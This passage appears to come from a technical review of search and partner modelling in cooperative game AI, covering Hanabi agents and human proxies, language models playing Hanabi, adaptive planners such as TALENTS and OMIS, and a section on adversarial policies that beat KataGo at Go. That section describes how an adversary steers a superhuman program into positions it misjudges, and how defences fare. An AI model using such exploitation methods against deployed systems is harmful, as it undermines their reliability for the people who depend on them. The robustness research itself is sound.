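| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

All of these agents outscored the clone in self-play. The agent trained without a penalty never lost all its lives in 5,000 games, so it had learned to avoid disasters. But it no longer played like a person, and both it and the agent with λ = 0.01 did badly when paired with the clone. Agents with stronger penalties worked well both with the clone and with each other. A very strong penalty brought back some of the clone's disasters, and the agent with λ = 0.70 scored zero in 113 games.

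A three-player test separates blunders from lost conventions more directly. A clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself, but 18.92 when it played with two proxies. An agent trained from that clone without the penalty averaged 3.99 with copies of itself and only 6.93 with the same proxies. The clone evidently followed the conventions well enough to play in a good team, and its low score with copies came largely from compounding blunders. The unpenalised agent could not play well even with the same two strong partners.

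This second comparison used the training settings chosen for the real proxies. With those settings, removing the penalty made scores collapse early and recover only slowly, so the agent did badly partly because it was a weak player in general. The eight-agent experiment doesn't have this problem, because its unpenalised agent played competently with copies of itself.

### Can a proxy surprise an agent?

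An agent trained only by self-play has never seen human play, so it doesn't know the proxies' conventions, and this lowers its score to 10.16. The challenge is a good test of this problem.

Play with the proxies is a much weaker test of how an agent copes with a person who departs from common human play, because the penalty in training discourages the proxies from departing from it. The selection of games also weakens the test. The lowest score among the 101,096 two-player games is 1, and a team that loses all its lives scores 0, so the proxies apparently never learned from a lost game. The released two-player games have a minimum score of 13 and average 23.37. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports an average of 18.52 in a separate sample from the same website and attributes differences between the two sets to this selection. The proxies are therefore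 much more like the expert pairs in Hu and colleagues' first experiment, who averaged 23.14, than like the beginners, who averaged 9.12 with the same human experts.

There are also only two proxies for each number of players, and they play well together. A thousand games give a precise average score with those two partners but little information about how scores vary among people. The released games don't identify their players, so entrants can't study how habits differ between people or persist from game to game.

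The designers answer part of this objection. The proxies' networks take the whole history of the game as input, so a proxy can change its behaviour after its partner does something unexpected, which is an advantage over a fixed list of rules. But if no person in the data and no copy in training ever made the move, the proxy was never trained to reply to it as a person would. A strange agent will probably score badly with a proxy, as it would with a person, but the size of the loss may depend on arbitrary details of the network.

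The extra training may also make the proxies too forgiving, since it removed nearly all zero scores from their games with each other. Real beginners often lose lives and may become confused after a bad hint. An agent whose search is good at rescuing a failing team would have few chances to show this ability when playing with the proxies.

Proxies designed to depart from common play would test search better. Researchers could train some on games that teams lost and have others reverse one convention while keeping the rest. Each agent could then play with these proxies with its search on and off. If search helped with the error-prone proxies but not with those that reverse a convention, that would support the view that it repairs blunders better than misread meanings. The designers say the final check on any proxy is to have people play with it, which they leave to future work.

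### Longer computation with programs as partners

Hanabi agents that search have continued to improve when playing with copies of themselves. Ataraxos, the program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, averaged 24.65 points in the two-player game when both players searched, with perfect scores in 77.5% of 10,000 games. These results are only slightly better than SPARTA's from 2019. With larger teams, Ataraxos got perfect scores in 89.9% of three-player games and 58.1% of five-player games. Two-player scores with copies have almost no room left to improve, and none of these scores show how the program would play with a person.

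Language models compute during play more loosely, by writing out their reasoning before each move. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, each in teams of two to five copies of itself. Models trained to reason at length generally averaged more than 13 points, and the others fewer than 10. When a prompt listed the possible identities of every card and asked for probabilities, the reasoning models mostly improved, while nearly all the others got worse.

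Such reasoning resembles search in that the model considers what might happen next, but no simulator enforces the rules, so the model can lose track of the game. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by having four of the best models keep their own notes on what each player knew, instead of receiving those deductions from the game's software. The average score fell by about 1.2 points for OpenAI's o3 and by about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. SPARTA, by contrast, rules out a possible hand as soon as a hint contradicts it.

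DeepSeek-R1 appears in both sets of experiments. It averaged 14.2 points in two-player games with a copy of itself and 5.43 with the human proxies. These averages are not comparable, because Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all three lives, whereas the proxy experiments scored those games as zero. DeepSeek-R1's median score with the two-player proxies was zero, so at least half of its games ended with the loss of every life. A written description of the H-Group conventions raised its average to 9.91, but the median stayed at zero.

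There is some evidence that language models misunderstand each other less than agents from separate self-play runs do. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. When Ramesh and colleagues added one Grok 3 Mini to teams of o4-mini, the mixed teams scored between the two. Perhaps both models had learned similar ways of playing from human writing, but one pairing is not enough to establish this. The experiment ran ten games for each team size and used models from 2025. Newer models may do considerably better.

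Another approach, used in *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), is to have a model write down how it expects its partner to understand a hint before giving it. This targets misunderstood hints more closely than counting possible cards does, but the prediction is only as accurate as the model's assumptions about its partner.

### Reasoning about hints with people

*The Convention Gap* analyses an older set of 2,040 recorded games in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written agents. These games are rare evidence about this kind of reasoning with human partners. Outer plays cards that are known to be safe and gives informative hints. Intentional selects an action for the person and gives a hint that should lead them to take it. Full does the same and also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

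The people took similar risks with all three agents. Based only on the literal content of the hints, the cards they played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing, but 34.4% failed with Outer and only 14.4% with one of the other two agents. The software assigned an agent at random for each game, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the result. Two participants supplied 53% of the plays, but the contrast with Outer also held in comparisons of the same person's plays with different agents.

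Choosing a hint by predicting the person's response is much simpler than piKL3's search and doesn't require thousands of rollouts. It evidently helped people understand what the agent meant, which is the problem that search on top of a trained policy handles worst. However, these agents follow hand-written rules, so the comparison doesn't show how well the same idea would work in a trained agent.

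Recent experiments with people have mostly been about other questions. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The study was meant to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Such questionnaires would be a useful addition to a test of piKL3 with and without search, since Siu and colleagues found that a team's score is a poor guide to whether people like their partner.

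## When the models inside the search are wrong, 2018 to 2026

In Hanabi, search depends on learned models of the hidden cards and of the partner. A Go program needs neither model, because Go has no hidden information and no partner. It still needs a value network to estimate who is winning in the positions where its search stops, and even a great deal of search may not correct the network's errors.

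### Deep search in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and it used that network to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

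The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. In the table, a visit is one simulated line of play in KataGo's tree search.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

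Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so its standard error is about 6 points. That is small enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the drop from 97.3%, but not for the drop from 82%.

In games that KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically over 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the decisive loss. More search made its estimates for these positions more accurate, but slowly.

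A rough calculation shows why. If a search considers three moves at every turn, looking d moves ahead takes 3ᵈ visits, so 4,096 visits reach between seven and eight moves ahead and ten million reach fewer than fifteen. If the loss becomes visible only after twenty moves, both searches stop too early and rely on the value network's estimate of the result. Real tree search searches deeper along the lines it rates highly, but the same faulty network helps to choose those lines. The search may also overlook a saving move if the policy network gives it almost no probability, much as piKL3's search cannot override an overconfident anchor.

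The last-life example in Hanabi was easier because the loss was immediate. In Go, the search detects a blunder only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the moves that punish it, or if the value network correctly rates the position as dangerous.

An earlier adversary exploited a mistake by KataGo's policy network. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search, but only 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move. The adversary's search had predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo still played without searching. When it simulated KataGo's search exactly, its win rate returned to 88%. A good model of the other player therefore made a large difference, though exact simulation was practical only because KataGo searched so little.

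Without further training, the stronger adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, and it had trained only against KataGo. Both probably contributed to the low win rates.

People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The same player beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Others have since beaten several programs in the same way.

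### Defences against new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from the kind of position that had caused it trouble. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, which used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000.

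Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the extra training on troublesome positions that later versions of KataGo had received. For the second, they ran nine rounds, each time training an adversary to find a new way to win and then training KataGo against it. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that strong Go programs usually use.

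They then trained a new adversary against each finished program:

| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

Each adversary in the first three rows was trained with 9% to 26% as much computing power as the program it beat. The fourth used more than its opponent, which had been trained only briefly. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because a low figure may only mean that the adversary's training went badly.

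Sixteen times more search cut the adversaries' win rates by 17 to 38 percentage points. Another adversary, which depended much more on shallow search, won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The benefit of search therefore varies greatly even among weaknesses in a single program.

To judge whether that benefit is large, Tseng and colleagues measure how fast a program's win rate rises with extra search against an adversary, and compare this with the rise against a copy of the program whose search stays fixed. Every defended program's win rate rose much more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against the program's own copy.

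The defences worked against the adversaries used in training. In the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo soon won over 95% of games against the latest adversary, using 256 visits per move. But the next adversary could beat it with a variation on the same idea. Amateurs can see what these variations have in common and answer them correctly almost every time, whereas KataGo seems to have learned each one separately. The extra training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the version from before the nine rounds beat the final one in 66% of games.

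Other researchers combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid handled a set of known troublesome positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable to them.

### Why exploitation differs from unfamiliar play

The adversary was trained to find KataGo's errors, so its 72% win rate does not estimate how often an ordinary stranger would beat KataGo. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game out of 10,000. The error hardly affects its average results, and its developers may never notice it. But an adversary trained to find the error can bring about such a position in nearly every game.

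KataGo's history fits this account. Many amateurs and professionals had used it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Presumably, few of the odd positions people had created led to such losses.

A rival in Diplomacy has a reason to look for the agent's worst mistakes. A Hanabi partner who plays strangely doesn't, and most strange moves there probably do limited damage. The expert's wins in Go show that a person can learn an agent's weakness from game records. Training can also produce exploitation by accident, as when a best response trained against a model that imitates humans learns that model's quirks.

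The Go experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often unfamiliar play causes trouble, but they show that heavy search can fail to correct a serious error even when the rules are known exactly and no information is hidden. Re-solving, a method used in poker, guards against many opponent strategies at once, but its guarantee doesn't extend to cooperative games.

All these Go programs also kept their weights fixed during play, so the same plan could work again in the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while opponents are trying to exploit it. Researchers have tried several ways of revising an agent's models while it plays with human partners.

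### Lowering confidence in the human model

The simplest revision is to trust the model less when its predictions fail. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this for robots that move near people. Its main example is a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking.

The drone's human model gives each step u a value Q(u), which is higher for steps that lead more directly to the person's presumed goal. The probability of a step is

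P(u | β) = exp(β Q(u)) / Σ exp(β Q(u′)),

where the sum runs over all possible steps u′. This is piKL's formula with a uniform anchor and β in place of 1/λ. Many researchers interpret β as how rational a person is. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as how well the model explains the person's current behaviour. Someone who walks round a spill that the drone can't see may be perfectly rational, but the model predicts their steps badly, so β should be low.

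The drone keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β, and updates it after every observed step by Bayes' rule:

b′(β) = P(u | β) b(β) / Σ P(u | β′) b(β′),

where the sum runs over all the values β′.

Suppose there are only two values, 10 and 0.05, and the drone predicts that a person will walk straight to a door. The person can step straight ahead, left or right. A sidestep adds 0.6 metres to the walk, so Q is 0 for a straight step and −0.6 for either sidestep.

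| | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 99.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| β = 0.05 | 34% | 33% | 33% |

The drone starts by assigning 98% probability to β = 10. It therefore predicts a step to the left with probability 0.98 × 0.0025 + 0.02 × 0.33, or about 0.9%. Fisac and colleagues allow a collision risk of up to 1%, so the drone may plan a path through the space on the person's left.

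The person then steps left. The new belief in β = 10 is

(0.98 × 0.0025) / (0.98 × 0.0025 + 0.02 × 0.33) ≈ 27%.

If the values of the steps stay the same, the chance of another step to the left is now 0.27 × 0.0025 + 0.73 × 0.33, or about 24%. That makes the path far too risky, so the drone must find another.

The drone's confidence in the high β recovers more slowly than it falls. The sidestep was about 134 times as likely under the low β as under the high one, but a straight step is only 2.9 times as likely under the high β. The person must therefore take five straight steps to restore the drone's initial confidence. The real system also moves its belief slightly towards equal weights between observations, so old steps gradually count for less.

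In their main test, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same space. They compared a drone that adapted β with two that kept it fixed, at 10 and at 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the adaptive drone kept further away from them and reached its own goal sooner than either of the others. When people headed for a goal the drone didn't know, all three kept a similar distance from them, but the adaptive drone arrived several seconds earlier.

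The recorded people could not react to the drone, and the planner also assumes that people don't react. To save time, the planner estimates a path's risk as the risk at its most dangerous moment. This estimate can be too low, and Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to correct it. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) runs the same kind of inference on special hardware.

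Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent, has a distribution over λ that resembles the drone's belief about β, but it never updates that distribution for a particular neighbour. Doing so could be informative. In the earlier example with two equally common types of player, one order was worth 0.05 more than the customary one. If a neighbour chose the customary order anyway, the probability that they were the λ = 0.1 type would rise from 50% to about 94%.

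Lower confidence helps less with an unfamiliar convention. If the hinter in the two-word game reverses the usual meanings, a guesser that trusts its model loses every round, while one that has stopped trusting it guesses at random and wins half. To win the rest, it must learn what the words mean to this hinter. Caution is also easier for a drone, which can keep its distance. The nearest equivalent in Hanabi is to rely on the literal content of hints, which makes many safe cards look risky.

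### Recognising a type of partner

An agent that has practised with several kinds of partner can try to work out which kind it has met. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) does this in a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. The method, TALENTS, prepares the agent in three steps:

1. Trained agents play many games together. A network learns to compress 50 time steps of one player's behaviour into eight numbers, and a decoder learns to predict the player's next 50 actions from those numbers and the current state of the kitchen.
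2. A clustering algorithm groups the compressed behaviours. Each cluster represents a type of partner.
3. A new agent trains with partners that the decoder generates from these clusters. The agent is told its partner's cluster and learns a suitable response to each one.

The training uses no human games. For the experiment with people, the original population was 24 agents that the researchers had rewarded or penalised for particular jobs, such as washing plates or delivering dishes.

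During a game, the agent has to identify the cluster itself. It gives every cluster a weight, w(c), and has the decoder predict the partner's next action for each. After seeing the actual action a, it updates the weights in two steps:

w′(c) = w(c) P(a | c)^η / Σ w(k) P(a | k)^η,

w″(c) = (1 − α) w′(c) + α/K.

The sum runs over all K clusters, indexed by k. η controls how strongly each observation counts, and α is a small number. The agent plays the response it learned for the cluster with the highest weight. With η = 1, the first line is Bayes' rule. The second line gives every cluster a small share of the total weight, so none is ever ruled out. This allows for a partner who may change type at any moment.

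Suppose there are two types, cook and dishwasher, and every action is three times as likely under the partner's actual type as under the other. The partner cooks for 100 actions and then switches to washing dishes. With Bayes' rule alone, it takes another 100 actions to cancel the evidence for "cook". With α = 0.01, the weight of "dishwasher" stays at about 0.7% while the partner cooks, and it overtakes "cook" on the fifth action after the switch.

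The TALENTS paper tested this by replacing a simulated partner with a different one halfway through a game. Without the second step, the agent failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half than the full version.

They also paired the agent with 12 programs it had not trained with, using agents from that population of 24 to build the clusters. In an open kitchen, it averaged 842 points, compared with 574 for GAMMA and 470 for an ordinary best response to the population. GAMMA also generates training partners from a compressed range of strategies, but trains one agent for all of them without dividing them into types. In a kitchen whose layout fixed each cook's duties, the ordinary best response scored 79 points and TALENTS scored 57. The researchers suspect that many of the partners generated for that kitchen were too incompetent for the agent to learn from.

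The researchers recruited 119 people online for the human experiment. Each person played one four-minute game with each of the three agents, in random order, in one of three kitchens. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and the best-response agent. People also rated it higher than the best-response agent for team fluency and trust. The researchers removed the games of inactive participants and the questionnaires of inattentive ones. Judging from the reported statistics, about 86 people remained in the score analysis and 64 in the ratings analysis.

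The experimenters didn't swap the human partner midway or have people play with the version that lacked the second step. The human results therefore support TALENTS as a whole but don't show how much it gained from following changes of strategy. During a game, TALENTS selects from responses it learned beforehand and doesn't simulate future play. In an unfamiliar state, the response it selects can still be a blunder.

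The researchers describe a guarantee that, with a new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than if it used the response to the closest known type. However, the update measures prediction losses, so the underlying theorem limits the agent's errors in predicting actions, not the points it loses. Two partners can act alike almost all the time and still require different responses at a decisive moment. The researchers also acknowledge that the method generalises only to partners whose behaviour resembles the training data.

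### Search with a partner model that learns

In piKL3, the simulated partner keeps following conventions learned in training even when the real partner's moves contradict them. OMIS, introduced in *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024), combines search with a model that can change its predictions during play through in-context learning. The network's weights stay fixed, but its input includes a record of the other player's behaviour, which it learns to use by training with many different players.

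One way to adapt to a new player is to continue training the network during the game, but a few observations are a poor basis for changing so many weights, and the results can be unstable. In-context learning avoids this. A single transformer, the type of network behind language models, supplies the three parts of OMIS:

- an actor, which proposes good responses to the current player;
- an imitator, which predicts that player's actions;
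- a critic, which estimates the value of a position.

The search uses the imitator to simulate the other player's moves and the critic to evaluate the state where a simulation stops. As the record grows, the simulated player should become more like the real one.

In the two-word game, suppose the imitator has trained with hinters from the club, four in five of whom use "red means left" while the rest use the reverse. Each says the wrong word 5% of the time. In the first round, the hinter says "red" and the right card turns out to be the winner. The probability that this hinter uses the reverse convention rises from 20% to

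(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

After a second round with the same result, it is about 99%. A search that uses these predictions would now play the right card after "red", while a search with a fixed human model would keep playing the left one.

A trained network only approximates this calculation. In *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, Jing and colleagues (2024) prove that an earlier version of their approach is equivalent to sampling an opponent with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. For OMIS, they prove that, under certain assumptions, the network comes to recognise the other player's policy and search improves on the actor. They report that OMIS adapts more effectively and stably than other methods in competitive, cooperative and mixed games.

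The record helps only if the network learned during training how to use it. If every training partner used "red means left", a hinter who does the opposite produces an unfamiliar record, and the imitator's predictions may be arbitrary. Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, address this by continually generating new opponents of different strengths and styles during training instead of using a fixed set. The generated opponents, like populations of training partners, can still omit a convention that people use.

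Other planners infer players' goals. In *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Kong and colleagues, 2024), an agent updates its beliefs about the other players' goals, both during a game and between games, and uses those beliefs to plan. It adapted to unfamiliar computer players after a few games. Knowledge of a player's goals often carries over to new situations more easily than knowledge of their habits, but knowing a Hanabi partner's goal doesn't help because everyone on the team shares it.

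Recent work uses language models as the imitator. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), two sides negotiate repeatedly, and a language model reads the earlier rounds and plays the opponent in simulations. When the model is unsure how the opponent would reply, it leans towards replies that favour the agent running the simulations. This can encourage the agent to test an offer and learn from the answer. In Hanabi, similar optimism could make a doubtful card look safe, and playing it could lose the team a life. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) cites another 2026 project by Jing and colleagues, in which a language model drives an agent's planning with cooperative partners.

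### Partners who change while the agent is learning about them

The negotiation method estimates the opponent's average behaviour over all earlier rounds. If an opponent accepts low offers for ten rounds and then refuses them for five, the method still predicts a two-thirds chance that the opponent will accept the next one. The method's designers argue that an agent can still adapt to a changing opponent, but its predictions for the next round may lag well behind the opponent's current behaviour.

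*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) treats this delay as a general problem. If the other player is also learning, a model fitted to past behaviour describes a policy the player no longer uses. The method simulates the other player's learning by working out how that player would best respond to the agent, how the agent would respond to that, and so on. It then mixes the resulting policies according to how closely each matches the player's recent moves.

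This approach assumes that people learn by moving towards a best response. A Hanabi beginner may instead copy the agent's last hint or become more cautious after losing a life. TALENTS makes no assumption about why a partner changes, but it can adapt only after there is evidence of the change.

### Known types, observations and computing time

The methods need different things before and during play:

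| Method | Needed before play | Observations needed | Computation during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-aware planning | One human model | A few to lose confidence, more to regain it | Updating about ten values and replanning |
| TALENTS | Games by many kinds of partner, and a response to each type | Enough to tell the types apart | One set of predictions per type |
| OMIS | Training with many kinds of player | Enough for the network to recognise the player | Simulations with a learned model of the other player |

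Confidence-aware planning needs no list of types, so it can react to behaviour that nobody foresaw, but it learns only that the model is failing. TALENTS and OMIS can learn what to do instead if a similar partner appeared in training.

An agent needs more observations when the types rarely behave differently. Suppose a Hanabi agent assigns a 5% chance to an unusual convention and wants to be 95% sure before relying on it. The odds must rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. If each relevant hint is three times as likely under the unusual convention, six relevant hints are enough. But if only one hint in five is relevant, the partner must give about 30 hints. The players can give at most 29 hints between them in a perfect two-player game. If each gives about half, the agent would need about two such games with the same person. Lower-scoring games can contain more hints, because every extra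 discard restores a hint token.

The agent may not find out whether it understood a hint until it plays the card, and a mistake loses a life. Two-player Overcooked is more forgiving, because the partner acts several times a second and a wasted trip across the kitchen does little harm. This may be one reason adaptation during a single game has worked well there.

An agent could carry over its record of earlier games with the same person. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that a longer record lets this kind of network distinguish more opponents but requires a larger network and more training.

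Search adds computation during play. piKL3 uses 5,000 rollouts per move. If each rollout contained ten partner moves, the agent would have to predict the partner's move 50,000 times for one decision. In *Know your Enemy* (2023), which tests tree search in the video game Pommerman, adding a learned opponent model made the search drastically slower. The researchers attribute the slowdown partly to their prototype, which ran the opponent's network on one position at a time instead of in batches.

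Shorter rollouts would require fewer predictions and limit how far errors in the partner model can add up, but the search would then rely more on its value estimates, which failed in Go. A Hanabi player can wait several seconds for a move, but an Overcooked agent has only a tenth of a second per time step. TALENTS can meet that limit because it only compares a few predictions and looks up a response.
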